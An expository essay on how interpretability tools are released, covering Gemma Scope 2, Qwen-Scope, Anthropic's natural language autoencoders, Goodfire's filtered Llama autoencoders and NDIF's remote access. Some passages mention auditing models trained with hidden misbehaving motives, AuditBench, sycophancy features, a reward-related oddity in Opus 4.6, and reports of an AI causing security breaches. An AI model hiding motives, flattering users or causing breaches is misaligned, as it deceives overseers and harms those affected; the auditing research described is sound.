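Google DeepMind has gone furthest in publishing dictionaries. In December 2025 it released a successor to the first Gemma Scope, built for Gemma 3. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the new suite, which has autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million entries.

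Most of them use JumpReLU instead of TopK. Each latent has its own learned threshold θ:

z = s if s > θ, otherwise 0

where s is the latent's score from the encoder. The number of active latents can therefore vary from token to token. To keep it near a target, training penalises the squared difference between the actual number and the target number, so users still get roughly the sparsity they chose.

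The suite also includes crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on four layers at once, because a model can spread one concept over several layers. The two smallest models also have transcoders that span all layers. McDougall and colleagues adapted every dictionary to the chat version of its model by training it further on Gemma's own replies. For some settings, they trained several copies of a dictionary from different random starting points, so researchers can check whether a latent reappears or was an accident of one training run. This would have been much harder if DeepMind had published only its best run.

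The project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total, according to Endigest, a site that automatically summarises technical posts. The licence lets anyone reuse the weights with attribution. However, the team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given lower priority to basic research on tools like autoencoders, so users probably shouldn't count on a third edition.

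Alibaba's Qwen team released a similar set of autoencoders, *Qwen-Scope*, in 2026. It covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, with TopK autoencoders for every layer and 50 or 100 active latents. The team used OpenAI's AuxK loss with OpenAI's weight of 1/32, and almost no latents died. The team presents the autoencoders mainly as tools for developers. For example, when one Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team ranked the latents by activation, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it. The model then kept to English.

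Gemma 3 and the seven Qwen models in the suite are useful and fairly capable, but their makers have stronger ones. Google's strongest models are the closed Gemini series, and Alibaba has much larger Qwen models.

### Anthropic's natural language autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder gives the researcher a list of active latents, and someone still has to work out what each one means. In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, which produces text directly. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description a few paragraphs long, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone.

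Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two together to lower the average of:

‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, AV the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives h in the middle of a fixed prompt, where a word would normally be. Reinforcement learning rewards it for descriptions that let the reconstructor closely approximate h. A private code could earn the same reward as English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Without that step, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. After that step, the reconstructions typically accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, rising to 60–80% by the end of training.

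To test whether the descriptions relate to the model's behavior, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to other words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

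The descriptions can also be wrong. The verbalizer might describe a passage about a historical dynasty by naming a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and try to confirm them by other methods. Errors about what the model was planning may be harder to catch than errors about the text, which are easy to spot.

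Anthropic has used the method on some of its best models. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the method's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. In a separate test, an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time when it used the method without access to the training data, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

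Anthropic has published versions for other companies' models but none for Claude. The eight files in the collection *NLA Models* are a verbalizer and a reconstructor for each of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, Google's Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic also released its training code, and the page for the Qwen verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, names the two public datasets used to train it, so outsiders can repeat the training.

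Researchers have already built on the files. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* uses a linear map to convert latents from Qwen 2.5 into Gemma 3's activation space, then has Gemma's verbalizer describe them. The descriptions reliably matched the original meanings. If this works more widely, a few good verbalizers could describe latents from many models. In July 2026 Anthropic followed the same release pattern with the Jacobian lens, a technique for finding words a model is working with but hasn't said. Anthropic used the lens to study Claude, published the code and offered a demonstration on open-weight models.

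### When someone else hosts the artifact

That demonstration runs on Neuronpedia, as do the ones for Gemma Scope 2 and the natural language autoencoders. These are arguably still direct releases, because the laboratories or their staff published the weights and code elsewhere, and both would remain available if Neuronpedia closed. However, people without the hardware for a 70-billion-parameter model would lose the only practical way to use some of these releases.

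Sites sometimes host a laboratory's tools with little involvement from the laboratory. Neuronpedia's page for one of OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI*, loads the weights from a copy in another user's account. The hosted version may also lack some of what the laboratory released. For example, Neuronpedia lists Qwen-Scope, but according to its page for the suite, visitors can't yet run their own text through it.

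An independent host can also publish competing artifacts alongside the laboratory's. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, invite outsiders to submit their own trained versions and ask for better tests of whether the descriptions are true. This gives users some protection against the laboratory publishing only a flattering selection, but only for models that outsiders can run.

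### What a laboratory can do that others can't

The usual argument for direct release is that laboratories have the computing power, and this is convincing for complete suites. Problems such as large numbers of dead latents also get worse with scale, so laboratories are likely to encounter them first and find solutions that everyone can use. McDougall and colleagues used a version of Leo Gao's fast sparse autoencoder code, and the Qwen team used AuxK, OpenAI's auxiliary loss for reducing dead latents. OpenAI's method has probably been more useful to other researchers than its GPT-4 viewer.

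The argument is now weaker for smaller artifacts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the main stage of the Gemma 3 27B version in a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours, an amount of compute that many university groups could manage. Lin and Chanin list autoencoders that Adam Karvonen trained on one layer of each of four Qwen3 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

The better argument for laboratories making these tools themselves is that they know more about their models. When Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, an outsider with the same tool might have guessed that the model was wrong about the user's native language, but only Anthropic could search the training data and find the cause. Google and Alibaba trained their autoencoders on text similar to the models' training data, which outsiders don't have.

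### The laboratory chooses what outsiders see

The main objection to AI laboratories releasing interpretability tools directly is that the laboratory also decides which model, layers and results to publish.

| Release | Model it describes | The laboratory's best? | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI autoencoders, 2024 | GPT-2 small | No | Weights, code, viewer |
| OpenAI autoencoder, 2024 | GPT-4 | Nearly, at the time | Viewer |
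| OpenAI sparse models, 2025 | The sparse models themselves | No | Weights, circuits, code |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes | No | Weights, demonstration |
| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | No | Weights |
| Anthropic's language autoencoders, 2026 | Claude models | Among the best | Published findings |
| Anthropic's language autoencoders, 2026 | Qwen, Gemma and Llama models | Not Anthropic's models | Weights, code, demonstration |

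In every case, outsiders can experiment on models that are old, small or made by another developer, but can only read about the best ones. A company that sells access to a closed model has obvious reasons to protect it, so this need not be an attempt to hide anything. But nobody outside the laboratory can search these models for features that it did not report.

A laboratory's choice of which layer a released verbalizer reads can affect what users find, even when the choice is well-meant. In the hidden-motive test, the output of a verbalizer trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the motive. Verbalizers trained on layers about two-thirds of the way through often produced descriptions of particular symptoms but not the motive behind them. The four released verbalizers all read layers about two-thirds of the way through their models, or slightly later. Someone who searched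 Gemma for a hidden motive with the released files and found nothing might have looked at the wrong layer. Because Anthropic published the training code, they could train another verbalizer for an earlier layer.

Laboratories can argue that outsiders don't need the best model to check a method. Gao and colleagues report that the results were similar in kind when they ran an experiment on both GPT-2 small and the GPT-4 family. The argument is fair for questions such as whether TopK works better than a sparsity penalty, but weaker for the features themselves, because the GPT-4 latents were messier.

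It also doesn't help with findings about one particular model. In one experiment, Anthropic told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number, and it answered 42. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this result appears impossible to reproduce through Anthropic's public API, so a paying customer could not confirm the behaviour or the explanation for it.

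## Goodfire's autoencoders for Llama and the startup channel

Goodfire, a startup founded in 2024, mostly studies other companies' models. It had no frontier model of its own to keep secret, so it could publish working autoencoders for some of the strongest open-weight models of the time. But it was also building a product on these autoencoders, and the product affected how Goodfire trained them, what it left out and how long the supporting services stayed online.

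### From a chat demo to downloadable weights

On 25 September 2024 Goodfire opened a website where people could chat with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct while turning its features up or down. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the autoencoder behind the site. Most interpretability research had reached the public only as papers or feature viewers, and Goodfire thought people would learn the technique's strengths and weaknesses only by using it.

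On 23 December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, an API for steering two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire named the Japanese company Rakuten and the AI safety organisations Apollo Research and Haize Labs among the early users, and promised to publish the autoencoders behind the API within weeks. It published them on 10 January 2025 and announced the release in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

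| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 19 of 32 | 50 of 80 |
| Latents | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Latents per number in the activation | 16 | 8 |
| L0 | 91 | 121 |

The file size implies that the autoencoder for the larger model has 65,536 latents. Each latent has 8,192 encoder weights and 8,192 decoder weights of four bytes each, so 65,536 latents take up about 4.3 gigabytes, the size listed on Goodfire's download page, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*.

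### Trained on conversations, at a single layer

For the preview, Goodfire used the older kind of sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' activations. It had noticed that the newer TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders seemed to have some latents active on a very large share of tokens. Investigating this would have delayed the preview, so Goodfire chose the simpler method. The January autoencoders started from the same Anthropic recipe.

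Goodfire trained all three autoencoders on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. It had also tried web text, which produced interesting features that were less useful in a chat. Its explanation was that many of the features controlling a chatbot's behaviour are active on the special tokens that mark whose turn it is, which web pages don't contain.

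Mixing chat data with web text produced more varied features but also more dead latents. The live latents seemed worse for steering, even when they were easy to interpret. Goodfire guessed that each feature had received too few examples, and that latents become interpretable earlier in training than they become good for steering. If so, users can infer little from a clear label about whether changing the latent will work.

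Claude wrote the labels. Goodfire gave it examples from the whole range of activation strengths, whereas OpenAI had shown GPT-4 only the excerpts that activated a neuron most. To score a label, Goodfire asked a language model to distinguish text that activated the latent from text that didn't. A harder version took the ten latents with the most similar labels and asked the model to pick the one true example from among three distractors. Goodfire admitted that the labels were often poor for some of the most influential latents. These tend to be active on punctuation and special tokens, so Claude would describe the token and miss the information about the conversation that Llama had stored there.

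With an autoencoder for only one layer, outsiders can't follow a concept from one layer to the next, as users of *Gemma Scope 2* can. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), which looks for the features that make a chatbot flatter its users, worked only at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the layer Goodfire had chosen, because the researchers believed no other layer had a public autoencoder. Neuronpedia's *fall update* had listed features from seven layers of that model months earlier. The researchers did check the choice of layer 19, and it was a reasonable place to look for something as abstract as flattery.

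### Turning a feature up

An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly. When Goodfire changes a latent, it therefore keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder missed, ε, and adds it back:

x = W_dec z + b_dec + ε

x_steered = W_dec z_steered + b_dec + ε

In the earlier example with French, code and legal text, the autoencoder rebuilt (3.1, 3.9) as (2.99, 3.98), so the error ε is (0.11, −0.08). Doubling the legal latent from 4.98 to 9.96 gives (5.98, 7.97), and adding ε gives about (6.09, 7.88). The model's remaining layers then run on this new activation. Steering doesn't change the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to capture.

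The preview also suggested which latents to change. It estimated how much each latent had raised the score of the token the model chose, relative to the average score of all tokens, and listed those with the largest effects.

Some latents steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. Goodfire suspected that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so an intervention at layer 19 changes only part of the concept. It also found "echoes", groups of latents that respond to much the same text. The sparsity penalty does nothing to prevent them, because two latents at strength 1/2 incur the same penalty as one at strength 1. Raising one echo was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but users often had to lower several to stop it.

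*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes a test in which Goodfire asked the larger model about the Andromeda Galaxy while steering it to talk like a pirate. Claude rated the replies for coherence and for how well they matched the style. At a steering strength of 0.4 a few bits of pirate speech appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 the model got the galaxy's size wrong but most other facts right. At 1 many facts were wrong, and some figures were in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was false, but Claude still gave the reply a high rating, presumably because nobody had asked it to check the facts.

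Goodfire used the same sort of judge to assess the autoencoders it released in January. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored steered replies from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance, so those scores could easily have missed the same kind of damage.

### Why a smaller dictionary was better for steering

In Goodfire's experience, dictionaries that are narrower and sparser than usual work better for steering, though it published no controlled comparison. A plausible reason is that a very large dictionary might have separate latents for pirate greetings, pirate insults and nautical vocabulary, so raising any one of them would produce only part of the behaviour. A smaller dictionary is more likely to have one latent for the whole style. Having few active latents helps in a similar way, since each one then accounts for more of the activation.

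The released dictionaries are narrow, with one at the bottom of the usual range of widths and the other below it. But they are not especially sparse, since their L0 values of 91 and 121 are close to the higher of the two settings in *Qwen-Scope*.

Goodfire expected wider dictionaries to work better for classification, where a program uses the latents to sort text into categories, because a fine distinction that is a nuisance in steering may be what separates two categories. It also expected the best layers for classification to be early or late in the model, depending on the task, while steering worked best near the middle. Goodfire designed the Llama autoencoders for steering, so they may be less suited to building detectors.

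Goodfire used its autoencoder for the 8B Llama model to build a classifier for the sentiment of financial text from three latents, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". The classifier was right 75% of the time, which is modest, but anyone can see why it reached each decision.

Goodfire suggested that crosscoders, which cover several layers, could be combined with methods such as Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside a larger one. A user could then choose a coarse dictionary for steering and a fine one for classification. Goodfire's Llama releases offer only one width and one layer per model.

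### Meta's licence

Goodfire calls the autoencoders open source, but users must accept Meta's licence for the matching Llama model, which is Llama 3.1 for the smaller file and Llama 3.3 for the larger one. Meta allows free commercial use, but companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission. Everyone must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, and anyone who distributes products built with the model must display "Built with Llama".

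These conditions hardly matter to a university researcher, who has already accepted them to download Llama. But they show that a startup working on someone else's model can't always choose its own terms the way Google DeepMind could for its Gemma autoencoders.

### The features Goodfire removed

Goodfire filtered the dictionaries before releasing them. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, chief scientist Thomas McGrath says the company looked for harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour.

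Goodfire removed about 30% of the latents from the Llama 3.1 8B autoencoder and 3.5% from the 70B one, which would be about 19,700 and 2,300 out of 65,536. Both figures include dead latents as well as harmful ones, and Goodfire didn't give separate numbers for the harmful ones, so 30% is not the share of the 8B latents that are harmful. Most of the difference between the two autoencoders probably comes from dead latents, since Goodfire trained both on the same conversations.

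The filtering affected the downloadable weights as well as the API. Goodfire states on the download pages for both the 70B and 8B autoencoders that it removed "toxic features" before release. The 70B file is still large enough for all 65,536 latents, and Neuronpedia has a page for latent number 65,498, so Goodfire probably set the removed latents' weights to zero instead of deleting them from the file.

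Latent 978 might be one of the latents whose weights were set to zero. Neuronpedia has no label for it and found nothing that activated it in 10,000 prompts from the chat data, but the same could be true of a dead latent or one that activates very rarely. Anyone with the file can count the latents whose weights are all zero, but can't tell from that count how many had been harmful or what they had represented.

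### Was the filtering worth it?

Goodfire argued that publishing the autoencoders added little risk because the Llama models did not seem capable enough to help much with biological weapons or mass persuasion, and an autoencoder doesn't make a model more capable. Most of the harmful latents concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which reflected what people had typed to chatbots in the training data. Goodfire said it would develop safety evaluations as it moved on to stronger models, and base a policy for future releases on them.

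This is a good argument for publishing the autoencoders, but it also counts against filtering them. Anyone who can run Llama on their own computer can fine-tune it to write graphic descriptions of crimes without an autoencoder. They could also train a new dictionary with the missing latents, because the dataset is public and Goodfire explained its method. The filter makes much more sense for Ember, since a company has good reason not to want customers producing such text on its servers.

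Removing a latent from the dictionary also doesn't change Llama, which can still write the same things. The concept remains in the model's activations, but the autoencoder now leaves it in the error term ε, where nobody can read it. Researchers therefore lose a way of noticing when the model is about to use that concept.

Safety researchers have several uses for the missing latents. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) made two models less abusive by suppressing the latents responsible. To find them, it fed a string of profane and derogatory words through each model's autoencoders, picked out the latents that were most active or active most often, and checked their labels on Neuronpedia. This left three to eight relevant latents per layer. The Qwen team instead used such latents to detect toxic text. It looked for latents that were active much more often on toxic text than on clean text, and flagged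 new text when they became active. Neither method is likely to work well with a dictionary whose makers have already removed those latents.

Audits are a more serious case, because an auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for. *AuditBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents can uncover behaviours that researchers have hidden in models, and gives them Goodfire's 70B autoencoder as one of their tools. The tool runs the suspect model on 50 prompts and takes the 50 most active latents at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then discards latents that concern only grammar or formatting, along with tokens whose latents don't form a coherent group. If the hidden behaviour depended on a concept that Goodfire had filtered out, the agent would never see the corresponding latent and might be wrongly reassured by its absence.

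The filter is harder to assess from outside when several latents represent the same concept. Goodfire may have removed one and missed another with a vaguer label, so an auditor can't assume that the released autoencoder fully covers a harmful concept or that the filter completely removed it.

Goodfire accepted that unfiltered versions were valuable for some research and invited safety researchers to request them by email. This is better than no access, but Goodfire decides who qualifies, and other researchers would also need its approval to repeat the work. Filtering the downloadable files probably hurt safety research more than it improved safety.

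### What survived when the API closed

In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its older posts saying that it had deprecated the demonstration site and the API. By April 2025, four months after the launch, the company was already using the name Ember for a general platform covering many kinds of AI model, and described the Llama service as an early application.

In September 2026 Goodfire still offered the weights of both Llama autoencoders on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in the versions it had uploaded in January 2025. A researcher with the right hardware can still use them to find active latents, steer the model or train a classifier.

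The labels were a bigger problem because Goodfire had left them out of the weights files and directed users to Ember for them. Someone who downloads the files now gets 65,536 numbered latents with no names. Ember's Auto Steer function, which chose latents and strengths from a short description of the desired behaviour, also depended on the company's servers.

Neuronpedia had already built a partial replacement for the 70B model. In November 2025 it began hosting the autoencoder, with new labels written by a language model and an API that lets people run their own text and steer the model. Each request can include up to four prompts of 256 tokens, which is enough to test a label but slow for a large experiment. Neuronpedia's *Goodfire · Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* was still online in July 2026.

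The new labels won't always match Goodfire's, and a name such as "conciseness" may now belong to a different latent or to none. A researcher who wants to repeat an experiment from 2025 therefore needs the index numbers of the latents it used. Researchers without the hardware to run the 70B model now depend on Neuronpedia, which Goodfire doesn't control.

### Working at a scale that academics rarely reach

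The best argument for the startup channel is that companies will pay for tools that work on the models they use. This gives startups a reason to solve tedious engineering problems that rarely lead to academic papers, and some of the results become publicly available.

DeepSeek R1 is an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In April 2025, Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two autoencoders for R1, the first public ones for any model of that size. One was trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. Because most researchers couldn't run R1, Goodfire also published databases of the text that most strongly activated each latent.

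R1 responded to steering in ways that Goodfire had not seen in ordinary models. Steering failed when applied from the first token of the chain of thought. It worked only after R1 had written its usual opening, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…", perhaps because R1 treats that opening as part of the prompt. Steering some latents too strongly also made R1 go back to its original behaviour before it became incoherent. If other reasoning models do the same, a company that steers more strongly to suppress dishonesty might get less effect.

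By February 2026 Goodfire had moved on to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the company recorded activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer, about 33 terabytes of compressed data. To run large models quickly, software merges text from different users into one batch and splits long documents into pieces. Goodfire modified one such program to copy out the activations without slowing the model down, then match each one to the right word in the right document. One machine with eight GPUs could process 14,000 tokens a second, so ten machines finished in six hours, compared with almost a week for a simpler approach on the same hardware.

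Those six hours on 80 GPUs come to 480 GPU-hours, which a well-funded university group could probably afford. The group is less likely to have several engineers with time to rewrite the software, which seems to give the startup a real advantage over academics.

Goodfire trained an autoencoder on the Kimi activations and used it to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote it. The company published an account of the engineering but not the autoencoder, which was not among the six models on its Hugging Face page in September 2026. The newest of the six, for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, dated from August 2025.

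### When the product changes

The money Goodfire has announced came mostly from investors, which also somewhat qualifies the argument that customers fund the research. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* (2025) named Anthropic among the investors and described Ember as the company's flagship platform. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Investors can support open research for longer than sales alone would, but they presumably expect it to lead to a business eventually.

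By then Goodfire had shifted its business toward helping companies control what models learn during training, which it calls intentional design, and extracting scientific knowledge from models in fields such as medicine. It said it would work "deeply and selectively" with partners. Its next product, Silico, is a workspace in which an AI agent plans and runs interpretability experiments. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire invites companies that train or fine-tune models to request access. According to the analyst firm Verdantix, individual researchers can also download a version for Macs.

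None of these products needs a public API for steering Llama, which would explain why Goodfire stopped running one. The main weakness of the startup channel is that what outsiders get, and for how long, depends on what the company is selling. Because Goodfire's first product was a steering tool, outsiders got narrow dictionaries trained on chats, and when the company stopped selling steering to the public, they also lost access to the labels and the servers. Goodfire still publishes, and its 2026 work on neurons came with a public atlas, but outsiders can't predict what it will release or maintain next.

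A sale could change Goodfire's priorities again. On 16 November 2026, Yicai's *OpenAI据悉曾考虑以超50亿美元收购初创公司Goodfire* relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, describes several conversations that summer between Goodfire and OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The talks also covered a possible partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. On the day the news broke, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess its models from inside the company.

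If OpenAI bought Goodfire, researchers could keep using the Llama and R1 files they had already downloaded. OpenAI would decide on future releases, and it has so far published working autoencoders only for GPT-2 small. Goodfire's staff would probably spend more time on models whose weights outsiders can't download.

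## NDIF and nnsight give researchers remote access to model internals

NDIF, the shared computing service at Northeastern University, loads open-weight models onto its own machines and lets researchers read or change any activation with code they write using the nnsight library. It doesn't supply features, as Goodfire's API did while it was running. That API let researchers steer Llama, but only with the features that Goodfire had found and decided to keep.

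### The case for access

This design follows from a view about what holds researchers back. As Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) argue in *NNsight and NDIF*, companies keep the parameters of their best models secret, and the best open models are too big for most university groups to run. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to hold them, at two bytes each. A group that owns enough GPUs still has to split the model across several machines and make its experiment work on the pieces. Commercial APIs spare their customers this work, but don't show them activations or gradients. (A gradient measures how much a small change in one number would change the output.)

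Published dictionaries help researchers find out which latents are active on a text, but researchers need to run the model itself to copy an activation from one prompt into another or to train a probe (a small classifier that reads information from activations).

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers to find out how far research lagged behind the available models. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field and dropped anything from before 2019, anything without experiments on models, and papers that studied only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models. For each remaining paper, they looked up the largest model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%. In 2019–2020, the median open model released was 2.7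 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

These figures are now two years old, and they depend on which papers one survey cited. Some older models had no MMLU score, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used the score of a model of similar size. More importantly, the figures don't show why researchers chose weak models. Someone testing a new method may prefer GPT-2 small because it needs little compute and earlier results exist for comparison. The team says that capable open models were scarce for part of the period, and that engineering barriers may explain some of the remaining gap.

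### An experiment as a graph

Researchers usually change activations with "hooks", functions they attach to a layer of a running model. This requires the experiment and the model to be on the same machine. NDIF's designers wanted to separate the two, so they represented each experiment as a graph that a user can save as a file and send to another machine.

The model's own calculation is already a graph, C = (V, A, E). V contains the values, such as activations, and A contains the operations, such as multiplying by a weight matrix. E contains the arrows, each leading from a value to an operation that uses it or from an operation to the value it produces.

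The user's edit is a second, much smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of arrows connect it to the model:

getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter carries a value from the model to one of the user's operations, and a setter carries a result back to one of the model's operations. Suppose a researcher wants to double the output of the MLP in layer 10. A getter passes that output to the operation "multiply by 2", and a setter passes the result to the addition that updates the residual stream. All later layers then use the changed stream. The intervention graph contains all such edits in an experiment.

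The combined graph must not contain a cycle. For a getter from v to a′ and a setter from v′ to a, there can be no path from a to v, or from v′ to a′. For example, writing layer 20's output into layer 10 would break this rule. Layer 20's output depends on layer 10, which would now depend on layer 20, so the computer could calculate neither first.

The experiment is still possible with two runs. The first saves the output of layer 20, and the second inserts it at layer 10. The researcher can put both runs into one nnsight "session", which keeps the saved vector on the server between them.

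### Turning "truth" into "lie"

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The truth is the" and three MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Slightly rearranged, the main lines of code are:

```
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    layer.mlp.down_proj.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
```

Here `layer` is the model's layer 16, counting from zero. The `down_proj` step multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's fixed vector and adds up the results, so its input is the list of neuron activations. The second line sets three of those activations to 10 on the last token of the prompt.

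Before this code runs, nnsight has downloaded only a description of the model, with the names and shapes of its layers but none of the weights. In the version described in the paper, the library then records each line of the indented block as operations in the intervention graph, without calculating any results. It can also check the code using dummy values that have the right shape but no content, which catches many mistakes before the researcher sends anything.

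At the end of the block, nnsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF with the prompt. (Without `remote=True`, the same code would run on the researcher's own computer.) NDIF puts the request in the queue for Llama 3.1 8B. When its turn comes, the model processes the prompt until it reaches `down_proj` in layer 16. A getter passes the neuron activations to the researcher's graph, which overwrites three of them, and a setter passes the edited activations back. The model then runs the remaining layers with these edits.

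The model's final output is a score for every possible next token. The third line marks this output with `save`, so NDIF sends it back to the researcher's computer. NDIF deletes other intermediate values as soon as no remaining operation needs them. The researcher's computer picks the token with the highest score, which is now "lie" instead of "truth".

One prompt is not enough to conclude that these neurons represent falsehood. A researcher would want to try other prompts, smaller changes and randomly chosen neurons, as Huang and colleagues did when they tested OpenAI's explanations. Each test needs only a small edit to the code, which is a practical reason to give researchers access instead of finished labels.

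Users can also copy a model's internal values from one prompt to another, a technique called activation patching. In another example from the paper, the model reads "The Louvre is located in the city of" and "The Colosseum is located in the city of". The code copies one vector, from the end of "Colosseum" in layer 5, to the matching place in the Louvre prompt, and the model's answer changes from Paris to Rome. Other examples train a probe or a small add-on to the model entirely on NDIF's machines, and the user then downloads only the trained part.

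When a model is too large for one GPU, NDIF sends the graph to every GPU that holds part of the model. To edit an activation split across several GPUs, NDIF collects the pieces, makes the edit and redistributes them. The user's code stays the same, so a researcher can develop an experiment locally on a small model and then run it on a large one.

### Many users, one copy of the model

NDIF keeps one copy of a model loaded and runs every researcher's requests on it. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, a request may take only a fraction of a second. On a university computing cluster, by contrast, a researcher reserves whole machines for a period and loads her own copy of the model, so ten researchers studying the same model load ten copies. Her machines stay reserved even while she is thinking about her results.

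Petals, an earlier system, divides the work of running a large model among volunteers. Each volunteer hosts a few layers, and a user's prompt travels from one machine to the next. To change an activation, the user has to download it, edit it and send it back. This keeps her code off other people's machines, but it moves a lot of data. In a model the size of Llama 70B, the activation for one token has 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens each, every intervention moves about 10 megabytes in each direction. NDIF runs the edit on the servers that host the model. If the user only wants to know how much more likely one answer became, the server can calculate that and return 32 numbers, one per prompt.

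NDIF applies each user's edits to a shared model only during that user's run. The original model stays unchanged, so one user's experiment doesn't affect another's. Users need permission from the model's maker because nnsight fetches the model's description from Hugging Face, where companies such as Meta control access.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic. Garçon lets researchers run arbitrary code inside a model, which makes it unsafe for them to share a copy, so each user needs a separate one. Version 0.5 of nnsight, which NDIF (2025) announced that June, reduced this difference by letting users run any code inside the block. This makes the library easier to use, but NDIF can no longer rely on a limited list of recorded operations to keep users' experiments apart, and presumably needs other safeguards.

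### What the speed tests measured

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared nnsight with three other libraries, baukit, pyvene and TransformerLens, on a machine with four H100 GPUs. All four took similar times to patch activations in models of 1.5 to 8.5 billion parameters, although TransformerLens took about three times as long to load the models. The choice of library therefore has little effect on patching speed for researchers with their own hardware.

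They then compared running an experiment on such a machine with sending it to NDIF. The task was activation patching on 32 sentences from a standard dataset. For each sentence, the model has to work out who received something. They repeated each measurement 128 times, and the table gives some of the average times in seconds.

| Model | Own machine: loading | Own machine: patching | NDIF: set-up | NDIF: patching |
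|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

NDIF's speed advantage comes entirely from having loaded the model in advance. Patching took longer on NDIF at every model size, usually by a third of a second to a second, because of network communication. With Llama 70B, NDIF saves about 43 seconds at the start and loses about 0.4 seconds on each batch, so someone with her own four H100s would catch up after about 114 batches. A serious experiment can easily run more than that. The speed tests can't measure NDIF's main benefit, which is to people who don't have four H100s.

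To compare NDIF with Petals, the team installed both privately on a server with one GPU and a network connection of about 60 megabytes per second. The two systems were about equally fast when the user only wanted the model's output. NDIF was much faster at activation patching, as expected given how much data Petals has to move.

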